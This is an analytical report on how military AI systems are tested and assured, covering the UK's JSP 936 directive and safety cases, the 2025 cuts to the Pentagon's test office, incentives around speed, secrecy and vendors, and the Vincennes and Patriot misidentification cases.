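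The Ministry of Defence bases the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A wrong label from the detector could lead to an artillery strike on a farmer's lorry, which might rate as Severe. If the team counts on the soldier to catch wrong labels, it might rate the risk as Moderate, and the Army could then approve its own project. But at the outset nobody has tested whether soldiers catch them, so a sensible team would repeat the assessment after the first crew trials.

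The criteria behind the ratings are in a separate toolkit. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion aid made with the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes the toolkit as unavailable to the public. Outsiders can therefore see who approves a Severe risk but not the criteria for that rating. The toolkit includes five opening questions, a tool for identifying the people affected and a page of questions on each principle, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles*.

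AI Knowledge Tree's *Case Studies* gives an example of how an assessment might begin. A team wants AI that recommends tactical and strategic decisions to a commander and frees several staff officers for other work. The team first looks up similar tools, and the ethical problems they raised, in a library kept by Dstl. It would also need to notice that the staff officers are the people most likely to spot a bad recommendation, so the project cannot count their checks as a safeguard if it removes their posts.

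### The responsible officers

Each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. By October 2025 there were 17, in bodies including the Army, the nuclear weapons establishment and the state-owned steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers set up processes, training and ways to escalate problems, but they do not test or certify systems.

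Each organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance that must rest on auditable evidence. If the ministry's equipment buyers develop the detector and hand it to the Army, the Army's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Before the Army uses a foreign-built model, the same officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

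For large or ethically risky projects, the Ministry of Defence recommends an ethics manager and an independent check on the ethics work. The project's safety or quality manager can also serve as ethics manager if they are competent and independent enough. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. The independent check is a "should", so a project under pressure could go ahead without one.

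### From requirements to retraining

The team next defines the detector's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work. For the drone, these might be daylight flights over farmland between two set heights. The team must analyse the hazards the AI introduces, including faults in its data, and report them to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole drone.

As under the American manual, a separate team verifies the model on its own data. The tests must cover the whole range of conditions, including the edges, and show that the detector behaves safely outside that range. In heavy snow, for example, it could stop showing labels and display the reason to the soldier.

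If the Army buys a civilian drone, the team must identify how military use differs from the use its makers intended. For example, software built to survey crops has probably never processed an image of a decoy tank. The Ministry of Defence requires tests for the resulting drop in performance.

Where AI takes over a job from people, the ministry allows teams to argue that it does the job at least as well as they did. This is reasonable, but teams need to be careful with averages. Suppose soldiers watching the video mislabel 5 per cent of civilian lorries, more or less at random, while the detector mislabels only 2 per cent, all of them the same make of farm lorry. The detector makes fewer mistakes overall, but anyone who drives that make is in much more danger than before.

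Once the drone is in service, the Army must monitor both its surroundings and the detector's performance "at an appropriate rate". If developers then retrain the model to recognise a new rocket launcher, testers must check that it finds the launcher and still does everything it did before. Ordinary users must take part in this testing. If the change alters the overall risk, the team must repeat the ethical assessment, and the new rating may mean that someone more senior has to approve the project.

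The directive does not specify how much existing performance a team may give up for improvements elsewhere. A version that finds ten more launchers but misses three more tanks might be an improvement for one brigade and dangerous for another. Someone also has to pay for the repeated tests. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the ministry has yet to turn its monitoring and reassurance duties into concrete contract terms. A supplier could deliver a good detector and fulfil its contract without having any duty to help check the next version.

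### How the directive joins the safety case

British defence contractors wrote safety arguments for their products long before the directive. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the 2007 edition of Defence Standard 00-56, which required a structured argument and diverse evidence that a system is safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment. Ministry of Defence guidance requires this argument, called the safety case, to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Under JSP 936, teams must add the risks particular to their AI to the safety case for the wider system.

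*Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current edition of the standard, requires the Ministry of Defence to make risks to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". The ministry must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost, and must reduce a tolerable one further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the American risk matrix, under which an official can accept any level of risk, though people still have to judge what is tolerable.

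The organisation that buys a system usually has a safety case for it, and the operating force can write another if it uses the system differently. If the Army bought a drone to fly over farmland and a unit wants to fly it over a city, the second case would have to cover the extra traffic and people.

For the detector, the main claim in the safety case might be that in daylight over farmland, wrong labels lead crews to report no more than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles the drone sees as targets. Three smaller claims could support it, here with invented test results:

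| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The detector labels at most 1% of civilian vehicles "military" | 12 errors on 2,000 civilian vehicles in the verification data | The test images are too similar to the training images |
| Crews accept at most 10% of wrong labels | Crews accepted 10 of 200 wrong labels in a trial | The errors in the trial were easier to spot than real ones |
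| The drone shows labels only in the conditions tested | Flight tests of a monitor that hides labels in poor light or outside the approved area | The monitor fails to recognise thin fog |

The argument is that if at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles get a wrong label, and crews accept at most 10 per cent of those labels, then crews report at most 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 of the vehicles, or 1 in 1,000. The measured rates were lower, at 0.6 and 5 per cent, but the claims use higher limits because the measured rates could be low by chance. Each limit holds with at least 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

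Laying the case out like this makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer might point out that the detector's real mistakes often involve vehicles that people also find confusing. If crews accepted half of those labels, up to 5 civilian vehicles in 1,000 would become targets. The layout also helps show which tests to repeat after retraining. The new version must be scored again on the verification data, and if it makes new kinds of mistake, the crew trial may need repeating too.

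Even a well-supported claim does not settle whether the system is safe enough. If the drone sees 10,000 civilian vehicles in a month, an error limit of 1 in 1,000 allows crews to report ten of them as targets. The accountable official has to decide whether that is tolerable. If a second soldier could prevent most of these errors at modest cost, the standard's principle would require the Army to add one, even though the drone already meets the limit.

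### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some thirty years, and they missed a fire hazard that careful work would have found.

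The detector has no thirty-year record, but a high test score could make its team just as complacent. A team that already believes the detector works may look for evidence that fits the claims in the table and neglect the column on how each claim could fail. It would be better to give that column to someone outside the team and let them choose some of the tests.

Senior officials may also see only a summary. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises its arguments and evidence. A clear report can make a weak crew trial look strong if it gives the percentage but leaves out how the testers chose the errors.

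### What is known about practice

In *Laying the Groundwork*, the Ministry of Defence says its responsible AI work is at a "formative stage". The report draws on the first annual statements from the responsible officers. More than half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and a minority were not yet using AI. Every officer reported a lack of suitably qualified people, which the ministry calls its most significant challenge.

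The officers also wanted more consistent contract terms. Without these and qualified staff, organisations risk duplicating each other's work and buying poor products. The Army said governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". Some organisations had found it useful to put responsible AI officers in individual units, where they can report incidents and pass on guidance much as safety officers do.

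The ministry concludes that its level of governance matches its AI activity, which seems inconsistent with a shortage of people to do the governing. The statements are also self-assessments, and the ministry published only a summary of them. It did not say how many projects were in each risk category, how many went to ministers, or whether anyone had stopped a project. The summary refers to "the report's recommendations" but does not list any.

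The Defence AI Centre, which supports AI projects across the ministry, has since published a practitioner's handbook. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates and checklists. They include model cards, like those the American mapping agency uses, and system cards, which document the larger system around a model. The handbook also sets out what evidence a team should gather and when to refer a problem upwards. Its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote the article.

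These templates should help small teams that have no assurance specialist. They also make it easier to repeat the Nimrod mistake, because a team can fill in every box on a model card without running any hard tests. The handbook treats assurance as a repeating cycle, which gives some protection if teams revisit the cards after each change.

PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who worked through the directive's requirements and identified eight areas of difficulty. These include whether evidence and argument are adequate, how people and AI interact, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. The worked example above shows the difficulty of judging evidence, since nothing in the directive establishes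 whether 200 wrong labels are enough for a crew trial.

Cockburn and Farrow interpreted the directive's text. They can predict from it where projects will struggle, but measuring how often that happens requires records from real projects. The AI Model Arena, a platform on which suppliers can try their models on defence tasks, may provide more test data. It opened in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality*.

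### NATO, Australia and China

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) lists four aims of NATO's published AI strategy: wider adoption, protecting the technology, countering malicious use and promoting principles of responsible use. The British ministry reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. With a common standard, an ally might not have to repeat all of Britain's tests on the detector, but it would still have to test the detector over its own terrain.

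A handbook for NATO's leaders from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) recommends measuring performance in terms that matter to an operation and monitoring models over time. Testers would still need a procedure for working out how many flights to run.

Australia's defence science organisation, DST Group, published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which includes a worked example applying the method to an "envisioned" tactical command system. Working through an imaginary system can reveal unclear questions with little effort, but it produces no error rates. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) lists ways forces might use AI, including distinguishing combatants from civilians and certifying personnel. The list helps officials see which uses need rules, but leaves the rules for testing to other documents.

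Analysts would also like to know how carefully China tests its military AI. Failing to find a public Chinese counterpart to JSP 936 would tell them very little, because a careful military has good reasons to keep its test methods secret. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that a country is equally likely to test well or badly. If 80 per cent of militaries that test well publish nothing, and 90 per cent of those that test badly, silence raises the probability of bad testing only from 50 to about 53 per cent:

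0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Published rules are limited evidence too. The public copy of JSP 936 replaces many references to other policies with "extant internal policy", and it does not show whether any particular British system has passed its tests. Accident reports, captured equipment or trial results from a foreign customer would be better evidence of how a Chinese system performs than the presence or absence of a directive.

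## Independent oversight and the incentives behind testing

Test rules do little good unless someone outside the programme reviews the results and objects when they are weak. In the United States, that job falls mainly to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office by more than half in May 2025, and in January 2026 he ordered the Defense Department to speed up its use of AI.

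### The 2025 cuts to DOT&E

In a memorandum, Hegseth told DOT&E to drop every function the law does not require and gave the department seven days to end the office's contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*.

Accounts of the office's earlier size differ because they count different groups:

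| Group | Before the order | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, including vacancies | 126 | 30 |
| Filled civilian posts, by GAO's count | 106 | At most 30 |
| People in post, by a defence official's count | 82 civilian, 12 military | 30 civilian, 15 military |
| Contractors | 100 to 200 | None |

The figure of 126 posts comes from GAO's audit, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of those posts were filled. The official's lower figure may leave out civilians on loan from the services, whom the department sent back to their own organisations. The contractor estimate comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest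 Broker’* (2025).

The office has since regained some posts, but figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, 64 per cent fewer than the original 126.

The $300 million saving is harder to check. If each of the 52 civilian jobs missing from the official's count cost a generous $250,000 a year, and each of 200 contractors cost $500,000, the total would be $113 million. Most of the saving would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the office's contracts with universities. Two Democratic legislators complained in an August letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), that the department had still not provided any analysis to justify the cuts. A year earlier, the department had told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

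DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes in each of the four years to fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counts a fall from 251 to 152, perhaps because it used lists from different dates. By either count, the list shrank by more than a third. Some programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, but DOT&E decided that some no longer needed its oversight. It stopped overseeing operational tests of the XM7, the Army's new rifle, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025).

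The Pentagon argues that DOT&E had outgrown its legal role and was slowing weapons programmes. Its spokesman said the order would return the office to its "statutory intent as an oversight body" and place more trust in the services. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, partly agreed, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office adds value but is "burdensome", and that scaling it back "might make some sense". Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist until 2021, predicted that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission".

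### What the smaller office can no longer do

The officers who assess weapon programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well. The average load rose from about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post to 3.8, even though the office had shortened its list of programmes. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, and an officer who knows little about jamming may approve a drone test that leaves it out.

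The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. GAO's findings concern weapons in general, but losing specialists probably matters more for AI than for most equipment, because methods for testing AI are still new.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor, keeps the department's central store of test data. When its work for DOT&E stopped, the office's staff had no access to that store for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they work on classified programmes.

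The office lost seniority as well as staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equivalent in rank to a two-star general, and lower-ranking staff took over that role on top of their own programmes. This makes the services less likely to listen, because a mid-level official will find it hard to persuade an admiral that a ship needs another test.

The largest gap in oversight may be in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for buying new equipment. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Its officers worry that the services could choose this route to avoid operational testing. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of an autonomous weapon even if it is bought this way, but there may be nobody from DOT&E to judge the results.

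GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught. Much of its evidence comes from DOT&E's own officers, who have an interest in getting their colleagues back. However, a year is a short time to find such a case, and a smaller office is less likely to discover one.

The department sent GAO technical comments, and DOT&E is now analysing its workload. Congress ordered a report on how the cuts affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not delivered it by May. Congress has also required the defence secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties.

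### Three people for Responsible AI

GAO examined "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy, in an October 2026 report. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO division running the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. There were 378 reported uses of AI across the department, or 126 for each of the division's three staff. The services and agencies have to apply the Responsible AI principles themselves, but they depend on the CDAO for guidance and tools.

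CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates the department's responsible AI work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Staff from four organisations said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

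GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Because the ten systems were hand-picked, these results cannot show how common the gaps are among the other 368.

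The January 2026 strategy did not cause either of these problems, because the council stopped meeting before the current administration took office and GAO's survey ended in August 2025.

The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. It may not act on them soon, because older GAO recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026. In June, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a follow-up evaluation of AI recommendations (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2026).

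CDAO leaders say the restructuring has helped. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said the move to a new under secretary had let it "move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). An official told DefenseScoop that abolishing the office's technology directorate had "minimal mission impact". The leaders and the auditors may both be right, because an office can get faster at delivering models while getting worse at checking them.

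### Deadlines and budgets

Deadlines mainly put pressure on programme managers and the officials who write contracts. A manager who skips a test saves time and money now, but users suffer later from any fault the test would have caught, and a different manager may have to deal with it.

The clearest documented case comes from a civilian agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which wanted AI to help draft plans for communities at risk of disasters. Officials would have missed their deadlines if they had written a new contract, so they used an existing one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the existing contract's terms did not let officials require the vendor to test the system after the award. This limit resulted from the choice of a faster contract, not from a decision that testing was unimportant.

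The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command will face similar pressure. Hegseth proposed it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone work under one headquarters, and a November memorandum scheduled its first operations for 1 October 2027. Vincent reports that officials must discuss the command's proposed buying powers with Congress by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass a law in time, the memorandum allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

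None of the milestones Vincent describes covers testing. If the command ends up both buying drones and directing their use, Congress will need to decide who tests them. A command with its own buying powers would need the same separation between developers and operational testers that the services have.

### Speed as the measure

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War changes what managers get credit for. It states that "speed wins" and orders the CDAO to measure "deployment velocity" every month for seven leading projects and to rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects the mission.

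Suppose one team takes two months to field a targeting aid that mislabels 5 per cent of vehicles, and another takes four months to field one that mislabels 1 per cent. The first team scores better for speed. Its higher error rate would show up under "mission impact" only if someone compared the labels with what was on the ground, and the strategy does not require that.

The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory rules. On its face, this power covers most of the AI testing rules described earlier, including the operational test manual and Directive 3000.09, because they are department policies. The strategy does not require the board to consult DOT&E or publish its waivers. In a speech that month, Hegseth said barriers such as testing "are now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

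The strategy ranks the risks of "imperfect alignment" below those of delay but does not define the phrase. AI researchers use it for a system that does not quite pursue the aims its users intend. The ranking, like the 30-day target for new models, applies equally to office tools and targeting tools.

Parts of the strategy could improve testing. One of the seven projects is meant to speed up simulation, another has elite units try out new ways of fighting, and each project has a single accountable leader. The strategy also calls for feedback from operators "within days not years". Whether that feedback improves systems depends on how often operators can tell that a system was wrong.

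These instructions do not prove that any team has skipped a test. They do show that a manager would expect to answer for delays rather than undetected faults, because late projects appear in a monthly report to the deputy secretary and undetected faults do not.

### Rivalry with China

Officials often justify this haste by citing foreign rivals, above all China. The unclassified strategy does not name China, but it calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future". Senior officials feel this pressure most, since they would be blamed for falling behind.

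If two rival countries both cut six months of testing, neither gains a lead and both field less reliable weapons. Each might still cut the testing for fear that the other will. That fear makes sense only if weapons usually work without the missing tests, because fielding a drone six months earlier is no advantage if it attacks the wrong vehicles.

The strategy also states that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI. If so, it has some time for testing. Competition with no end point is also a poor reason for emergency rules, because the emergency would be permanent.

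A capable rival is also a reason to test more. Chinese engineers would look for inputs that fool American detectors, and it would be less damaging if American testers found them first. It is not publicly known whether China is gaining time by testing its own systems less thoroughly.

### Secrecy

Secrecy limits outside oversight because overseers cannot object to results they never see. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. POGO reports that the Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen security. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says the concern was that other countries could use AI to work out American weaknesses from the reports.

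The concern is serious. A language model could go through 25 years of reports in an afternoon and list every weapon with a recurring sensor fault, when a person might take months just to read them. With AI systems, an enemy may also be able to use a detailed account of a failure to cause it again.

However, the way the Pentagon removed the reports did little to address this. POGO found that anyone with their web addresses could still open them on the same website on 17 August, and it has since posted its own copies. Foreign intelligence services had 25 years to save copies, so ordinary readers were the most likely to lose access.

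The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report, one that needs no special handling. POGO argues that another law requires this version to be published and that removing the reports appears to be illegal. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that in July the Pentagon also refused to let GAO publish its yearly review of the F-35 fighter, for the first time in two decades of such reviews.

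Publication matters a great deal to DOT&E because its main power is to inform. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when the annual report comes out, "the press picks it up, Congress pays attention to it", and the services then have a reason to fix the problems it describes. Members of Congress can still read classified versions, but voters are less likely to question them about faults that the public cannot read about.

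Keeping less secret would preserve more of this pressure. For example, DOT&E could publish whether a detector met its requirement and how many tests it went through, while withholding any camouflage pattern that defeated it.

### Vendors' control of data and models

Vendors have commercial reasons to withhold the training data that testers need, because a rival could learn from it. Bot Mutiny reports that when GAO surveyed the ten AI systems, an Air Force respondent complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

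The government often gives up access when it signs the contract. Officials on the mapping agency's Maven programme told GAO that they struggled to work out which rights to data and intellectual property they needed. They held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff and still wanted more training. The government may pay for rights it never uses, but if it buys too few, it may be unable to hire another company to test or replace a model.

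Vendors can also add AI that the buyer did not ask for. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance and found that it came with a chatbot. Without a requirement for the chatbot, testers had no standard to test it against. A weapon programme could likewise receive a new AI feature in a routine software update.

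The contract terms that CNAS recommends to guard against hidden AI would also require vendors to share how they designed and built a system. CNAS also wants the department to give contractors and testers common, validated simulation tools, so that testers could, for example, compare two vendors' detectors over the same virtual forest.

The January strategy may help testers because it requires AI programmes to publish how their parts connect in enough detail for another company to replace a part. Testers could use the same connections to attach their own monitoring tools, but they would still not see the training data unless the contract covers it.

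Vendors may know less about how their systems perform than buyers assume. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI companies do not yet have a mature system for testing high-stakes national security uses. Access to a company's test records is little help if the company never ran the relevant test.

### Legal immunity

Fear of lawsuits makes many civilian manufacturers test their products, but American law weakens this incentive for military equipment. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. If a faulty detector led artillery to fire on its own side, the wounded soldiers could receive military benefits but not damages from the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so a farmer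 abroad whose lorry the detector mislabelled could not sue under the Act.

The government contractor defence protects suppliers. The Supreme Court set out its terms in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. A supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it can show that:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
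- the equipment met them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The last condition rewards suppliers for disclosing known dangers, but it may also discourage them from looking for new ones, because a company that never tests its detector in fog will have no fog-related failures to disclose.

The first condition may be hard to meet for a learned model, because the government may have approved only a performance target, such as finding 90 per cent of tanks. A court could decide that such a target does not precisely specify the feature that failed. AI suppliers may therefore have less protection than they expect, which would give them more reason to test.

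The effect of these rules on testing is mostly inferred. Suppliers also care about winning the next contract, and the government can require tests in the current one. Immunity probably does the most harm when the contract does not cover testing and the fault is hard to notice.

### Incentives that favour testing

Soldiers stop using equipment they distrust, which gives developers a reason to make it reliable. False alarms in the F-16's ground-collision system are one example. CNAS warns that the unusual tactics a machine-learning system discovers can hinder its adoption if operators and testers cannot understand them. The department's 2022 plan presents Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by building trust.

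This incentive works only for failures that users can see. Pilots notice when a jet pulls up for no reason, but an analyst may never learn that a model missed a missile launcher. It also works only if users are free to stop using the system. Under the January strategy, systems are judged partly by how much people use them, and exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a funding review. A unit might keep a tool switched on to satisfy its superiors, even if it distrusts the tool.

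Armed forces also have a strong reason to avoid killing their own people, but the US services still tested equipment poorly before Congress set up DOT&E in 1983. In the 1960s, the Army gave troops in Vietnam the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and it jammed in combat. Congress cited failures of this kind when it created the office. Faults that harm foreign civilians create less pressure for good testing, because the victims have no voice in the organisation.

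Commanders have to answer for how they use a weapon, and NSPM-11 restates this for AI. A commander who may face an investigation has good reason to ask for test results. But commanders usually receive equipment that someone else bought and tested. They can refuse to use it, or limit where their units use it, only if they know about its faults.

The Pentagon's plan to trust the services more depends heavily on these incentives. They probably prevent many bad decisions, but they work best when someone independent has already measured how well the system performs.

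### The case for speed

Hegseth said in November 2025 that the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The reasoning is that troops are already in danger without the new equipment. Suppose a tool that spots incoming drones would save four lives a month. If the tool turns out to be sound, six months of extra testing would lead to 24 avoidable deaths, and nobody would hold a hearing about those deaths.

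Let *p* be the chance that the tool has a serious fault, *H* the number of deaths the fault would cause, *b* the lives a sound tool saves each month and *t* the months of testing. If the tests would reliably find the fault, they are worth the delay when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *t*

If a system has a 20 per cent chance of a fault and would otherwise save four lives a month, six months of testing is worthwhile only if the fault would kill more than 96 people, while one month is worthwhile if it would kill more than 16.

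Supporters of faster fielding can also argue that AI goes out of date quickly. Officials at the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared infrastructure for AI, told GAO that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. Early fielding also produces data from real operations, which test ranges cannot fully reproduce.

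Testers also have an incentive to be too cautious, because an official who approves a faulty weapon may face an inquiry, while one who delays a good weapon rarely does. Programme officials were surely right to call some DOT&E tests wasteful.

These are good arguments for not waiting until every doubt is gone, but weaker ones for cutting independent testers. The formula depends on *p*, and for a new kind of system the best evidence about *p* comes from tests. The risk is also easier to accept when a force can field a tool gradually. If one unit uses the drone detector for a month while testers watch, that unit gets the benefit early and a serious fault harms fewer people.

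The evidence also suggests that much of the delay arises elsewhere. The officials who spoke to GAO complained about market research, contract approvals that can take a year, and a shortage of data scientists and engineers. A smaller DOT&E does not fix any of these problems. GAO also found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies mostly failed to involve testers early, so testers may find faults late, when repairs are slow and expensive. By August 2026 the department had not carried out any of the 13 recommendations in that report, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

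Fielding a system early can also cause delays. The remote viewing system on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker, for example, did not work as intended and needed a substantial redesign. A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the DOT&E cuts could themselves delay programmes, and the two months without test data support this.

The department could test faster without learning less from its tests. CNAS suggests revising safety rules written for crewed aircraft, since a crash of an uncrewed drone on an empty range is expensive but kills nobody. A trusted monitor also lets a team update its software faster, as it did in DARPA's dogfights.

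Good test design also saves time, because testers need fewer flights to answer a question when they choose them well. According to Zacharias, DOT&E's experts taught the services how to do this "without breaking the budget". The 2025 order removed many of the people with this expertise.

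## Documented failures and what they show about testing

Few accidents involving military AI have led to a published inquiry. The fullest evidence of how a tested system can hit the wrong target comes from two older air defence systems, Aegis and Patriot, which followed rules that engineers wrote. Much like a modern targeting team, their crews had minutes or seconds to decide whether to believe what they were told about an object on a screen.

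### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The Airbus was on a routine flight to Dubai, and all of the roughly 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis system combined a long-range radar with computers that tracked aircraft and controlled missiles. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to.

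The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the crew's mistakes from the ship's data tapes. One operator was checking the airliner's transponder, a radio that replies with an identifying code. His equipment picked up replies from a set distance, which did not adjust as the aircraft moved. For almost 90 seconds the operator left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator reported an F-14 fighter, although the airliner sent a civilian code throughout its flight.

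A few minutes later, another crew member began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the tapes show that it never stopped climbing. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and the officer advising him on air threats did not look at the small readout on his own console. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on a gun battle with Iranian boats.

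A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the crew member who reported the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack everyone expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The crew therefore made the worst errors, but the design helped to cause them because operators had to move a transponder setting by hand and the main display did not show altitude.

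Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. The investigating admiral worked for Crist's command, which was responsible for the ship, so the conclusion that nobody was culpable deserves more caution than the evidence from the tapes.

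No test of the radar alone could have found these faults, because its readings were accurate. A test would have had to include a stressed crew, a surface battle and an airliner climbing out of an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. The inquiry recommended that some target drones follow airliner flight profiles in live missile exercises, which suggests that earlier exercises had not done enough of this. It also recommended displaying altitude on the large screens and having the transponder setting follow the aircraft.

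### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Patriot did its main job well. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the American crews' 11 engagements.

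The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly". It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and to their headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone".

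The board also criticised the Army for running Patriot largely automatically and training operators to trust its software. This would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries watching that traffic could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If they made two million, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal misclassification, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, and the chance of at least one would be about 86 per cent. A test with 1,000 friendly flights would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing an error that rare.

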